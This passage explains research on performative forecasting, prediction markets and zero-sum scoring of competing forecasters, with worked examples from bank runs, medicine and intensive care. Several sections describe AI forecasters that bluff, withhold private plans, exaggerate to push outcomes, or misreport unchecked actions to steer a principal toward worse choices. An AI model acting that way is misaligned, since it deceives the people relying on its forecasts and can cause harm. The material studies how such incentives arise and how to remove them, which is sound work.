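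The table shows that two traders are not enough to remove the incentive to push outcomes in a prediction market. Competition limits what either of two platforms can do because a viewer can leave one for the other. But depositors who read the market forecast react to the combined figure, and each of two equal traders still controls half of it.

One dominant trader is enough to make the public forecast wrong. Suppose that in the same example an AI has half the capital, thousands of tiny traders share the rest, and the market opens at 20%. In equilibrium the AI reports 68.9% and the others report 61.6%, which is the true chance, but the public forecast is 65.2%. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that this might suggest looking at the individual forecasts instead, but if all readers did so, those forecasts would start to influence the event.

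In a live market, the small traders could profit by pushing the public forecast back toward 61.6%. The model rules this out by fixing everyone's share of the capital. That assumption is reasonable if the AI has far more money than they do, or if it trades just before the market closes. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites theoretical and empirical work suggesting that well-funded traders can keep prices from reflecting the available information for meaningful periods. The small traders would also need to know how the public will react to a forecast. The model assumes everyone knows this, but a dominant AI might be the only trader that does.

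### Waiting and bluffing

A market scoring rule rewards honesty on a trader's last trade, but someone who will trade again may gain by misleading the others first. Hanson admitted in a note to his 2003 paper that its case for honesty ignored this possibility. He later co-wrote *Gaming Prediction Markets*, which examines it.

One of their examples involves two fair coins. Alice sees one, Bob sees the other, and the market is on whether both show heads, so it opens at 25%. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. If both trade honestly at the first opportunity, Alice expects 0.22b and Bob expects 0.35b. If Alice sits out the first round and Bob knows she will, these amounts swap. The total stays the same because it depends only on the first and last forecasts, and the last forecast reflects both coins either way. Alice gains by waiting because she expects to earn more from her coin once she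 knows Bob's.

Alice can also bluff. Suppose she sees tails, so the event is impossible. Cutting the forecast from 25% to zero earns her 0.29b for certain. If she pretends to have seen heads and raises it to 50%, she loses 0.41b on that trade. But if Bob has heads, he then raises the forecast to 75%, and Alice gains 1.39b by cutting it to zero. Bob has heads half the time, so the bluff also earns 0.29b on average.

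Bob stops at 75% because he knows that Alice may be bluffing. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium of a simplified game in which Alice, in her first trade, must either be honest or pretend to have heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Alice and Bob can't both trade honestly in equilibrium, because if Bob trusted Alice and had heads, he would raise the forecast to 100%, and she could then win an unlimited amount from him.

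Whether honest trading is an equilibrium depends on how the traders' private information is related. Suppose traders are forecasting whether a factory used good or poor materials, and each has bought one of its products. With good materials, 1% of the products break in the first month, and with poor materials 10% do. Once we know which materials the factory used, learning that one buyer's product broke doesn't help us predict whether another's will. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders' signals are independent given the outcome, as they are here, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium under the log rule (provided that every signal is informative and no two signals lead to the same belief). A buyer who waits loses profit to the others, because their evidence overlaps with the buyer's.

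The coins are independent until the outcome is known. If the event fails and Alice has heads, for example, Bob must have tails. When signals are independent until the outcome is known and each always adds information to the others, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to trade honestly right away. If trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades.

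*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extends this to other kinds of information and other scoring rules. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, like a barometer reading and a cloudy sky for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. They are complements if each is worth more, like the temperature and the dew point, which predict rain much better together than apart. Traders with strong substitutes rush to reveal their signals in every equilibrium, while those with strong complements delay as long as possible. A sponsor can't always prevent the delay by changing the scoring rule, because some sets of signals aren't substitutes under any rule.

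Chen and colleagues propose a discounted rule, under which later trades earn less. The market's forecast then approaches the one that uses everyone's information, and the gap shrinks exponentially. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, design markets in which traders do best by being honest, without any special conditions on how traders influence each other's beliefs. The sponsor has to accept a larger worst-case loss, which Ghoneim and Williamson prove is the smallest possible for such markets.

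An AI's knowledge of its own plans is also private information, and the AI may gain by withholding it. Suppose an AI can push an event's chance to 95% and the market opens at 50%. If it trades at once, its expected gain is 0.49b. If public evidence is about to lead the other traders to 20%, the AI can raise its expected gain to 1.34b by waiting for them to trade. If the evidence points to 80%, waiting reduces its expected gain to 0.09b. An AI that can influence events therefore gains most by waiting when the other traders are about to move the forecast in the wrong direction.

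## What if the competing forecasts themselves change the event?

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that zero-sum scoring cancels any gain from shifting an event's probability. This holds when rivals anticipate the shift, but a rival who has already committed to a forecast may be left with a wrong one. When people read forecasts and act on them, honesty therefore depends on who reports first and which reports the public sees.

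### Reporting at the same time

Suppose Alice and Bob submit forecasts at the same moment, and each receives their own Brier score minus the other's. Bob reports the fixed point. Alice reports a figure that differs from it by δ, and this moves the true chance by κδ, where κ is the number of points the event moves for each point she moves her report. Bob's forecast is now wrong by κδ and Alice's by (1 − κ)δ, so her expected score is

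(κδ)² − ((1 − κ)δ)² = (2κ − 1)δ².

If κ is below one half, this is negative and Alice does best to report the fixed point as well. If κ is above one half, she gains by misreporting, and gains more the further she misreports. Honesty is therefore stable only if changing one report moves the event's true chance by at most half as much. When κ is above one half, the true chance ends up nearer to Alice's false figure than to Bob's, which would have been correct if she had been honest. The threshold is the same for small misreports under the log score and other smooth proper rules, because for small errors the divergence is nearly proportional to the squared gap.

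Suppose an event has a fixed point of 60%, and readers follow only Alice, with an influence of 0.6. If she reports 0%, the true chance falls to 24%. Bob's report of 60% is then off by 36 points and hers by 24, so she expects to outscore him by 0.072. If Bob anticipates this and reports 24%, Alice does better by reporting 100%, which raises the true chance to 84%. For any fixed pair of reports, at least one of them could do better by changing theirs. In equilibrium, Alice chooses at random, reporting 100% about 54% of the time and 0% otherwise, while Bob reports about 57%. She outscores him by 0.049 on average, and neither forecast ever matches the true chance.

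Publishing the average of the two reports halves each forecaster's influence. Suppose the event moves by 0.3 points for each point of the published average, so that κ is 0.15. If Alice's and Bob's reports are distances a and b from the fixed point, her expected score is 0.7(b² − a²). She should therefore report the fixed point, 60%, whatever Bob reports. In the prediction market with two equal traders, the public forecast for the same event was 62.7%, because each trader was scored against an opening forecast of 50% that couldn't respond to the event.

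### Jumping to another fixed point

The formula also covers large misreports, with κ as the average influence over the whole distance. This matters when there are several fixed points, as in the bank run example, where they are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose readers follow only Alice. If Bob reports 10%, she can report 90%. The true chance then also moves from 10% to 90%, so κ is 1. Her forecast is exactly right and Bob's is off by 80 percentage points, so she scores 0.64. Alice can gain in the same way when Bob reports either of the other fixed points, so none of the three is stable.

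Averaging the reports also helps here, but only partly. The published average is halfway between the two reports, so Alice gains if readers' reactions move the true chance to her side of that average. Suppose Bob reports 90% and she reports 0%. The newspaper publishes 45%, some depositors calm down, and the true chance falls to 41.5%. That is closer to her report than to Bob's, so she gains 0.064. If Bob reports 10%, the highest average she can produce is 55%, by reporting 100%. The true chance is then 53.8%, slightly closer to Bob's report, so she loses.

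The only equilibrium is therefore for both to report 10%. This happens to be the good outcome, but the harm done by bank runs does not affect the result. If depositors' reactions were mirrored, so that the middle fixed point was 40% instead of 60%, the only equilibrium would be for both to report 90%.

### Publishing one forecast and hiding the rest

Hudson also analysed plain forecasts under a different arrangement, but left the results out of the paper to save space. The principal names one forecaster in advance and publishes that forecaster's report. The others read it and then submit their own forecasts, which stay secret until the outcome is known.

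Suppose Alice is the forecaster whose report the principal publishes. If she reports p, the true chance becomes f(p). Bob's secret forecast can't change the event or Alice's score, so he faces an ordinary proper scoring rule and does best to report f(p). His expected score, before subtracting hers, is G(f(p)). Alice's expected relative score is therefore

[G(f(p)) − D(f(p), p)] − G(f(p)) = −D(f(p), p).

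If Alice makes the event more predictable, Bob benefits just as much, so her relative score reflects only her inaccuracy. Her best possible score is zero, which she gets only by reporting a fixed point.

For the event with a fixed point of 60% and an influence of 0.3, a report of p differs from the true chance by 0.7(p − 0.6). Alice's expected score is therefore −0.49(p − 0.6)², which is highest when she reports exactly 60%. Reporting 67.5%, which was best under the absolute Brier score, would now lower her expected score by 0.0028.

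The half-influence threshold also disappears. With an influence of 0.6, Alice's expected score is −0.16(p − 0.6)², which is still highest when she reports 60%. But the penalty for an inaccurate forecast shrinks as the influence approaches one. In the earlier example, where the AI reported 0% although the only accurate forecast was 80%, the same report lowers Alice's expected score by only 0.0006, so training with noisy scores might not correct it.

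Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a game in which one player chooses the forecast and earns an absolute score, while a second player chooses the probabilities used to compute that score and does best by matching what the forecast causes. If both choose at once, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first, it takes the response into account and goes back to exaggerating. Alice also moves first in Hudson's arrangement, but Bob's score is subtracted from hers, which cancels whatever she could gain from anticipating the response.

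Alice is scored on the same quantity that Boeken and colleagues estimate from repeated outcomes. They note that a principal who knew the true distribution that a forecast induces could calculate this quantity directly, but would then not need the forecast. Bob supplies that distribution, but the principal still needs Alice's forecast because Bob's report stays sealed until the event is over. If the principal opened it early and acted on it, Bob's forecast would influence the event too.

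### When no forecast is accurate

In the stylised epidemic, where only a forecast above 50% triggers social distancing, no fixed point exists. Alice's best report under the Brier score is 50%. Many infections are then certain, Bob reports 100%, and she loses 0.25. Her forecast is the least inaccurate one available, but a principal would have to pay her a fixed fee, which wouldn't affect her choice of report, to take on such questions.

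Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public forecasts can exist, but didn't say how to find them. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find them efficiently, even if the influence function has jumps. The algorithm may randomise, and its forecasts only have to pass a chosen set of statistical tests for agreement with the outcomes.

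That standard is weaker than a fixed point. In the epidemic, a forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between forecasting 49.9% and 50.1%. Many infections would follow about half the time, so the forecasts would pass any calibration test too coarse to separate the two figures. But Bob sees which figure the principal has published and knows for certain what will happen, so Alice would still lose about 0.25 every time. A well-informed rival can therefore expose a kind of inaccuracy that statistical tests miss.

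### All forecasters agree, and none of them minds where

Hudson proves that if at least one fixed point exists, all the forecasters predict the same fixed point in every equilibrium of this arrangement. If there are several fixed points, no forecaster prefers one to another. The reasoning extends the case of Alice and Bob. Each hidden forecaster reports f(p), so the published forecaster's expected score can reach zero only at a fixed point, where all the reports match and every forecaster's expected score is zero.

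The result depends on naming the published forecaster in advance. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob both submit sealed reports and the principal then tosses a coin to decide which to publish. If Bob reports a fixed point r and Alice reports p, her expected score is

(p − r)(f(p) − p).

She gains whenever readers' reactions to her report would push the true chance past it, further from Bob's. In the bank run, if Bob reports 10%, she can report 78%. The newspaper publishes her figure half the time, which makes the true chance 80.2%, and she wins by a wide margin. The other half of the time, it publishes Bob's, and she loses by almost as much. On average she gains 0.015. She also gains from similar misreports if Bob reports 60% or 90%.

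Hudson's companion theorem shows that for any zero-sum scoring rule, any number of forecasters and almost any fixed point, there is a continuous influence function under which a forecaster gains by leaving that fixed point. The theorem leaves out only the forecast that gives every outcome the same probability, and under the Brier score, a forecaster can gain by leaving that one too for some influence functions.

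The table shows which of the accurate forecasts in the bank run example Alice and Bob could both settle on under each arrangement, using Brier scores.

| What the public reads | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's report, submitted at the same time as Bob's | No | No | No |
| The average of two simultaneous reports | Yes | No | No |
| One of two simultaneous reports, drawn by lot | No | No | No |
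| Alice's report, which Bob sees before he answers in secret | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Accurate forecasts of bad events

The last row of the table also shows the limit of Hudson's arrangement. Alice expects a score of zero whether she publishes 10%, 60% or 90%. She no longer gains from making the bank's fate more certain, but she has no reason to save the bank either.

Hudson regards the arrangement as second best for this reason. A principal who reads a forecast of disaster will try to prevent it, and success would make the forecast wrong, but Hudson doesn't think this is a robust reason to expect that bad outcomes will rarely be fixed points. In the bank run, depositors who read a forecast of 90% try to protect themselves by withdrawing their money, which makes the forecast come true.

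The problem is starker in medicine, where *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) calls it a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients whom a model expects to die anyway. If the model forecasts a 90% risk of death, they withhold the treatment, and 90% of such patients die. If it had forecast 20%, they would have treated the same patients, and 20% would have died. Both forecasts are accurate, so a forecaster in Alice's position expects to score zero with either.

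Indifference is also a weak safeguard, because any other preference, however small, can determine which forecast the AI publishes. An AI that had picked up a slight taste for dramatic predictions could publish 90% without lowering its score. Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety in training methods that ignore a forecast's influence, since the fixed point they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point and not on any goal. Hudson's arrangement is less reassuring, because Alice has to work out how readers will react to each possible report in order to find a fixed point. She therefore knows what every accurate forecast would bring about and can choose among them.

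A principal who knows which outcome is worse can use the forecaster's indifference to steer her away from it. Suppose Alice is fined 0.01 whenever a bank run happens. Her expected fine is about 0.008 higher if she publishes 90% than if she publishes 10%, which is enough to make her favor the lower forecast. The fine also makes her forecast slightly less accurate, because it gives her a small stake in the outcome. She lowers her report to about 9.4%, and the true chance becomes about 9.8%.

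Whether indifference is an improvement depends on how the forecaster would otherwise have used its influence. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every test of agreement with outcomes and still have the largest squared error of any available forecaster. Suppose an event is a coin toss if the forecast is 50%, but certain if the forecast is 100%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the 50% forecast makes the event needlessly unpredictable. An absolute score would reward a forecaster for moving to 100%. That is useful if the event is two drivers keeping to the same side of the road, but harmful if it is a bank run. Hudson's arrangement removes the reward in both cases.

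## Can competing forecasters tell a decision maker which action is best?

Many forecasts affect an event only because someone acts on them. A decision maker can therefore ask how likely the event would be under each available action, instead of how likely it is overall. If all the forecasters know what each action would do, competition between them can make their answers honest enough for the decision maker to pick the best action.

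### A separate forecast for each action

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting exactly 70%. The unit then withholds the extra care, 90% of these patients die, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.13. If the forecaster had reported 90%, the extra care would have saved most of them, but the expected score would have been −0.65.

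The unit could instead ask for the risk with extra care and the risk without it. The correct answers, 20% and 90%, don't depend on what the forecaster says. Separate forecasts with and without social distancing would also solve the problem in the stylised epidemic, where no single forecast was accurate.

Asking what would happen under each action works only if the forecast affects the event solely through the action chosen. Boeken and colleagues prove that otherwise, we can't be sure an accurate conditional forecast exists if we know only which things can influence which. A newspaper can't fix its bank run forecast by asking what would happen if the central bank guaranteed the deposits, because depositors would still read the answers and react to them. The central bank could avoid this problem by asking the same question in private.

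### Forecasts that nobody can check

The principal takes one action and sees one outcome, so the forecasts for the other actions never receive a score. In the intensive care unit, a forecaster can report a 90% risk of death without extra care and 95% with it. Extra care then looks harmful, so the unit withholds it, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.09. Honest forecasts would have led the unit to provide the care, and the forecaster's expected score would have been −0.16.

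The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010. In their example, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has a 25% chance. Suppose the first action is surgery, the second is a drug, and the good outcome is a cure. The doctor chooses whichever treatment has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%, so the doctor operates and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for surgery and 25% for the drug, the doctor prescribes the drug and the expected score rises to about −0.19.

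Nobody can detect the lie afterwards, because the forecast for the drug is accurate and nobody finds out how well surgery would have worked. The forecaster gains because the drug's failure is easier to predict than the result of surgery.

The damage can be much worse than in this example. Suppose surgery works 80% of the time and the drug 5%. The forecaster's expected score is −0.16 if the patient gets surgery and about −0.05 if the patient gets the drug. It therefore does best by reporting that surgery works less than 5% of the time, and the patient gets the drug, which almost always fails.

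Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when a single forecaster advises a principal who always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "cured" and "not cured" doesn't affect the score. They required only quasi-strict properness, which means that the forecaster does strictly best by being honest about the action the principal takes and never gains by lying about the others.

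With two outcomes, the shape of G, the expected score of an honest forecast, shows why the standard can't be met. A forecaster who can make any action look bad can get the principal to take whichever action has the highest G. If the rule is symmetric, G is the same at 25% and 75%, and because G is strictly convex, it is lower at 50%. The forecaster therefore prefers an action that works 25% of the time to one that works 50% of the time, while the principal prefers the reverse. The principal can't fix this by also scoring the forecasts for the other actions, because Boeken and colleagues show that a proper rule can depend on those forecasts only through the choice of action they lead to.

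Asymmetric rules can help, because a large enough bonus for a cure makes the forecaster want the treatment that works best. But the principal must then put a value on every possible outcome. Even with such rules, according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), later work found that a single forecaster can be made to reveal no more than the expected value of the recommended action. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still treats Othman and Sandholm's result as "a known boundary" for principals who always follow the advice.

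In the surgery example, the forecast for the chosen treatment is accurate, but Boeken and colleagues show that this forecast can be inaccurate if the principal reacts to forecasts differently. Suppose the principal takes an action with a 50% chance of success whenever the forecasts are nearly correct, and otherwise takes an action that is sure to fail. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.25. A forecaster who reports a 10% chance of success for the second action, which is enough to make the principal take it, expects −0.01.

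Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market's current forecast is that developer A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires B, the expert has nothing to correct and earns nothing. If the manager hires A, the expert expects to earn 0.01 under the Brier score for correcting a ten-point error. The expert therefore gains by pushing the forecast for B below 70%, so that the manager hires the worse developer.

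### Two forecasters and an optimistic principal

Hudson's solution is to apply zero-sum scoring to forecasters who all know the same things. Each forecaster reports a forecast for every action. The principal takes an action a, observes the outcome x, and pays forecaster i

S(p_i,a, x) − average of S(p_j,a, x) over the other forecasters,

where p_i,a is forecaster i's forecast for the action taken. The forecasts for other actions don't enter the score.

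The principal also has to decide what to do when forecasters disagree. Hudson's rule, which Hudson calls optimistic, is to believe the most favourable forecast for each action and then take the action that looks best. If Alice gives surgery a 20% chance of success and Bob gives it 50%, the principal treats it as 50%. The most favourable forecast is the one the principal likes best, so the principal must be able to compare forecasts but doesn't have to write down a value for each outcome.

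If every forecaster knows the true chances and reports them, they all expect a score of zero whichever action the principal takes. An action whose results are easy to predict helps all forecasters equally, so none of them gains by steering the principal toward it. This makes honesty an equilibrium. But the principal must also rule out other equilibria in which forecasters agree on a lie and the principal takes a worse action.

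Hudson proves that there isn't. The first step is to show that every forecaster's expected score is exactly zero in any equilibrium. An honest forecaster can't expect less than zero, because no rival's forecast can beat the truth on average, so a forecaster who expected less would switch to honesty. Since the scores add up to zero and no forecaster expects less than zero, none can expect more.

Suppose surgery is the best treatment, and some forecast makes a treatment look better than surgery really is. The principal goes by the most favourable forecast, so they choose a treatment because of a false forecast, since no treatment is really that good. Another forecaster can tell the truth about the chosen treatment without changing the choice. The truthful forecaster expects to outscore the one who exaggerated, and so expects a score above zero. No forecaster can expect that in equilibrium,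 so in equilibrium nobody makes any treatment look better than surgery really is.

Suppose instead Alice makes surgery look worse than it is. Bob can then report its true chance of success. No other treatment looks better, so the principal chooses surgery and Bob expects to outscore Alice. Alice therefore can't do this in equilibrium either, and the principal always chooses surgery. Each forecaster's score for surgery is strictly proper, so they all report its true chance of success.

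In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose Alice and Bob both say that surgery works 20% of the time and the drug 25%. The principal chooses the drug, and both forecasters expect a relative score of zero. But if Bob changes his forecast for surgery to 50%, the principal chooses surgery, and Bob expects to outscore Alice by 0.09, the square of her 30-point error. If Alice instead claims that the drug works 60% of the time, the principal chooses the drug, and an honest Bob expects to outscore her by about 0.12.

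### Why the principal believes the more favourable forecast

Suppose the principal is cautious and believes the less favourable forecast for each treatment. Alice says that surgery never works, and both forecasters are honest about the drug. The principal prescribes the drug, and Alice and Bob both expect a score of zero. Bob can't expose the lie by reporting 50% for surgery, because the principal still believes Alice and doesn't operate. Lying neither raises nor lowers Alice's expected score, so this is an equilibrium in which the principal takes the worse action. An optimistic principal would believe Bob and operate, which would test Alice's forecast.

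The drawback is that optimism is hard to commit to. If Alice warned that an operation was likely to kill the patient and Bob said it was safe, an optimistic principal would have to ignore Alice's warning. In equilibrium the forecasters agree about the action taken, so the principal never has to do this, but their agreement depends on their expecting the principal to ignore such a warning.

Hudson therefore also analyses a principal who averages the forecasts for each action and takes the action with the best average. With two forecasters, the result still holds if the principal's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom.

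Averaging works because Bob can cancel Alice's influence. Suppose she says that surgery never works and that the drug works 25% of the time. Bob can report the true 50% for surgery and claim that the drug never works. The averages are 25% for surgery and 12.5% for the drug, so the principal operates. Bob's forecast for surgery is correct and Alice's is off by 50 percentage points, so he expects to gain 0.25. His lie about the drug doesn't lower his score, because the principal doesn't prescribe it.

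With three forecasters, one may not be able to outweigh the other two. Suppose surgery works 90% of the time and the drug 60%, but all three forecasters say that surgery never works, while being honest about the drug. If one of them switches to 100% for surgery and 0% for the drug, the averages are 33% and 40%, so the principal still prescribes the drug. Nobody can gain by changing their forecasts alone, so the bad choice is an equilibrium. Two of them could gain by changing theirs together, and Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate like this.

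Another remedy is to leave one forecaster, chosen at random, out of the average with a small probability. This breaks the bad equilibrium in the example with three forecasters. When the principal leaves out one of the two who say that surgery never works, a forecaster who reports 90% for surgery and 0% for the drug can get the principal to operate, and then outscores the others. Hudson's preprint states this result for any number of forecasters, but leaving out one at a time isn't always enough. If four forecasters tell the same lie and one switches to reporting 100% for surgery and 0% for the drug, leaving out one of the others still gives averages of only 33% for surgery and 40% for the drug. The principal would sometimes have to leave out two.

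A simpler method works for any number of forecasters. The principal picks one at random and takes the action that looks best according to that forecaster alone. A forecaster who corrects a lie might then get the principal to act on the correction. In equilibrium, every forecaster's report favours the same action, so the random draw doesn't affect which action the principal takes.

### Why the scores must be zero-sum

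Hudson also proves that no other kind of score can achieve this if the scoring rule must be symmetric and work for any preferences the principal might have. The designer can only choose the underlying proper rule and add a term that depends solely on the rivals' forecasts.

The straight lines from the representation theorem show why, at least for two forecasters and a smooth G. Suppose Alice receives her own proper score minus an amount that depends on Bob's forecast and the outcome. If Bob reports r and the true chance is q, the expected value of that amount, L(r, q), is a straight line in q.

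When both forecasters are honest, Alice must expect the same total for every action. Otherwise she would make some actions look worse so that the principal takes the one that gives her the highest expected total. G(q) − L(q, q) must therefore be the same for every q, and we can set it to zero by adding a constant. So the line for a report of r meets the curve G at q = r.

Alice must also have a reason to correct Bob. Suppose both have reported r for the best action, whose true chance is q, and the principal is about to take a different action. If Alice reports the truth and the principal changes course, she expects G(q) − L(r, q). This must be positive, or the shared lie would be stable. The line L(r, q) therefore lies below G everywhere except at q = r, where it touches the curve. The only such line is the tangent at r, which by the representation theorem is the expected score of Bob's forecast.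 So the amount subtracted from Alice's score must be Bob's score.

For example, subtracting G(r) instead would also make Alice indifferent between actions when Bob is honest. But suppose they both say that surgery never works, when it really works half the time. Under the Brier score, G(0) is 0, so Alice would expect a score of −0.25 if she told the truth and the principal operated. She would therefore prefer not to correct the false report.

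The uniqueness theorem also requires that each forecaster do strictly best by reporting honestly on whichever action the principal takes, even if its rivals lie. The December 2024 preprint omits this condition, while the version published in 2025 includes it in the definition of what the rule must achieve. Without the condition, a designer could alter a zero-sum rule for combinations of forecasts that never occur in equilibrium, and the equilibria would stay the same. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident and would have to build in zero-sum scoring deliberately.

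### How accurate are the other forecasts?

A forecaster has no reason to lie about an action the principal won't take, but also no direct reason to be accurate about it. Competition still limits the errors, because if Alice's forecast for such an action is bad enough, Bob can exaggerate the action's prospects until the principal takes it and still be closer to the truth than she is.

Suppose surgery works 50% of the time and the drug 45%. To make an optimistic principal prescribe the drug, Bob has to forecast just over 50% for it, an error of about five points. Bob gains from this if Alice's forecast for the drug is off by more than five points, so in equilibrium her forecast must be between 40% and 50%. If the drug works only 25% of the time, Bob's error would have to be about 25 points, so Alice can forecast anything from 0% to 50%. The principal therefore gets accurate forecasts for actions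 that are almost as good as the best one, but may get very inaccurate ones for bad actions.

A forecaster might give a 0% chance to an outcome that an action could produce. The log score puts no limit on the penalty for this mistake, so a rival could exploit it by getting the principal to take that action, however bad it is. The Brier score limits the penalty, so such forecasts can remain in place.

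A principal may want accurate forecasts for other actions too. In Hudson's example, developers want to train an AI system that proposes actions by rating the predicted results of its proposals. They can carry out only one action in each situation, so they have to rely on forecasts for the rest. If those forecasts were wrong, the developers would train the system to propose the wrong kind of action.

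The principal can make honesty strictly best for every action by taking an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one, and the best-looking action otherwise. This rule tests any lie that a rival doesn't share. But it works only if the forecasters never make mistakes. If their forecasts for a terrible action differ by a hundredth of a point, the principal may have to take that action. With the optimistic and averaging rules, small errors still lead to an action close to the best, for any reasonable preferences.

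A safer method is to choose at random among a few good actions. Chen and colleagues prove that a single forecaster can be made strictly honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken, but few principals would accept even a small chance of a disaster. With competing forecasters, the principal can limit the random choice to actions that would be acceptable if the truth were known.

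Suppose three treatments work 90%, 85% and 5% of the time. The principal uses the best one 98% of the time and reserves the other 2% for any other treatment that seems to work at least 80% of the time. If Alice and Bob both said that the second treatment worked only 40% of the time, the principal would never use it. But if Bob reported the true 85%, the principal would use it 2% of the time, and in those cases Bob would expect to outscore Alice by about 0.20. So in equilibrium they are both honest about the first two treatments. They may be wrong about how bad the third one is, but they can't make it seem to meet the 80% threshold.

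Hudson's proof applies to optimistic principals who meet three conditions. First, making an action look better never removes it from the list of actions the principal might take. Second, making one action look worse never removes a different action from the list. Third, if a changed forecast leaves an action off the list, the probabilities of the other actions stay the same. In every equilibrium, such a principal chooses each action with the same probability as if they knew the truth.

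The principal can make the chance of taking a second-best action as small as they like, but the incentive shrinks with it. Averaged over all cases, Bob gains only about 0.004 from correcting the forecast for the second treatment, a gain that training with noisy scores might miss.

### Vague actions and long lists

Conditional forecasts lose their advantage if the actions are too vague. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. If a forecaster predicts that the diner won't enjoy the meal, the diner may order something cheap. The forecast then affects the event again, because "go to this restaurant" doesn't specify what to order.

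Competition doesn't fully remove this influence. An optimistic diner follows the higher forecast, so a forecaster who exaggerates can still outscore a rival who doesn't. As with simultaneous forecasts of a single event, exaggerating benefits the forecaster when the influence is greater than one half.

The principal can describe the actions in more detail, such as a particular dish at a particular restaurant, but then there may be a huge number of them. Hudson shows that the principal can choose among them by splitting them into two halves and asking what will happen if the final choice comes from each half. The principal keeps the better half and repeats the process with new forecasts until one action remains. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions and about twenty for a million.

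To see why the forecasters stay honest, suppose a diner has a 70% chance of enjoying a pizzeria's pizza and a 40% chance of enjoying its salad. At a noodle bar, the chances are 80% for the soup and 30% for the stir-fry. Once the diner has picked a restaurant, only two dishes are left, and by the main theorem the diner orders the better one. Everyone can foresee this, so choosing the pizzeria amounts to choosing the pizza, and choosing the noodle bar amounts to choosing the soup. The first comparison is therefore between 70% and 80%, and the main theorem also applies to it. The forecasters expect a score of zero from every later round, so they have no reason to prefer one branch of the search. The extra payments based on rivals' forecasts that the uniqueness theorem permits could give them such a reason, so the method doesn't allow them.

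The principal can save time by first asking a forecaster which action the search will end with, then comparing that action with all the others as a group. If the forecaster named the best action, this single comparison confirms it, however long the list. If the forecaster named a worse action, the comparison shows that a better one exists, so the principal rejects the named action and the prediction is wrong. The best action is therefore the only accurate answer, and an ordinary proper score is enough to reward it.

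These methods reduce the principal's work but not the forecasters'. A forecaster can't predict what would happen if the final choice came from a group of half a million actions without knowing which of those actions is best.

The principal also has to decide how finely to describe the outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company that may replace its old software. The company values software that exceeds its target at 10, software that meets the target at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0.

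| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| New software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

With the full forecast, the company keeps the old software. If the forecast only separates success from failure, and the company values each group at the average of its two outcomes, the new software looks better, by 7.75 to 7.40. The simpler forecast is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't show that most failures of the new software are major.

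Merging the two kinds of success does no harm, because the company still keeps the old software. Ideally, the forecasters would make simplifications like this but keep the important distinctions. Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward can reliably get a single forecaster to do this, because the principal can't tell what a simplified forecast has left out.

With two forecasters, Alice groups the outcomes and Bob may split her groups further. Alice earns more for a simpler grouping. But if Bob's split changes the principal's decision, Bob gains, and Alice loses more than she could have earned by simplifying. In equilibrium, Alice gives the simplest grouping for which no further split would change the decision, and Bob repeats it. In the software example, she would merge the two kinds of success and keep the two kinds of failure separate. Hudson and colleagues also combine this method with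 zero-sum scoring, so that the forecasters report probabilities for the groups as well.

### Forecasters with the same knowledge

All of Hudson's results about choosing actions assume that every forecaster knows the true chances of each outcome under every action. The first step of the proof depends on this assumption, because an honest forecaster is guaranteed an expected score of at least zero only if no rival knows more. Bob can correct Alice's forecast for surgery only if he also knows how well surgery works. If he knew less than she did about one treatment, she could gain by steering the principal toward it.

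This assumption is hard for human experts to meet, because they usually have different training and evidence. AI systems can meet it more easily, because the principal can use the same model for every forecaster. Hudson and colleagues do this in their experiments, so all the forecasters have the same information. But identical forecasters can also make the same mistakes. If both copies wrongly believe that surgery rarely works, neither expects to gain by predicting otherwise, and the principal prescribes the drug.

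## What happens when one forecaster knows more than the other?

Suppose Bob knows nothing about two treatments and gives each a 50% chance of success. Subtracting his score leaves Alice with the incentives of an absolute Brier score, as it would with any rival who always says 50%. Hudson uses this kind of limiting case to explain why forecasters need the same knowledge.

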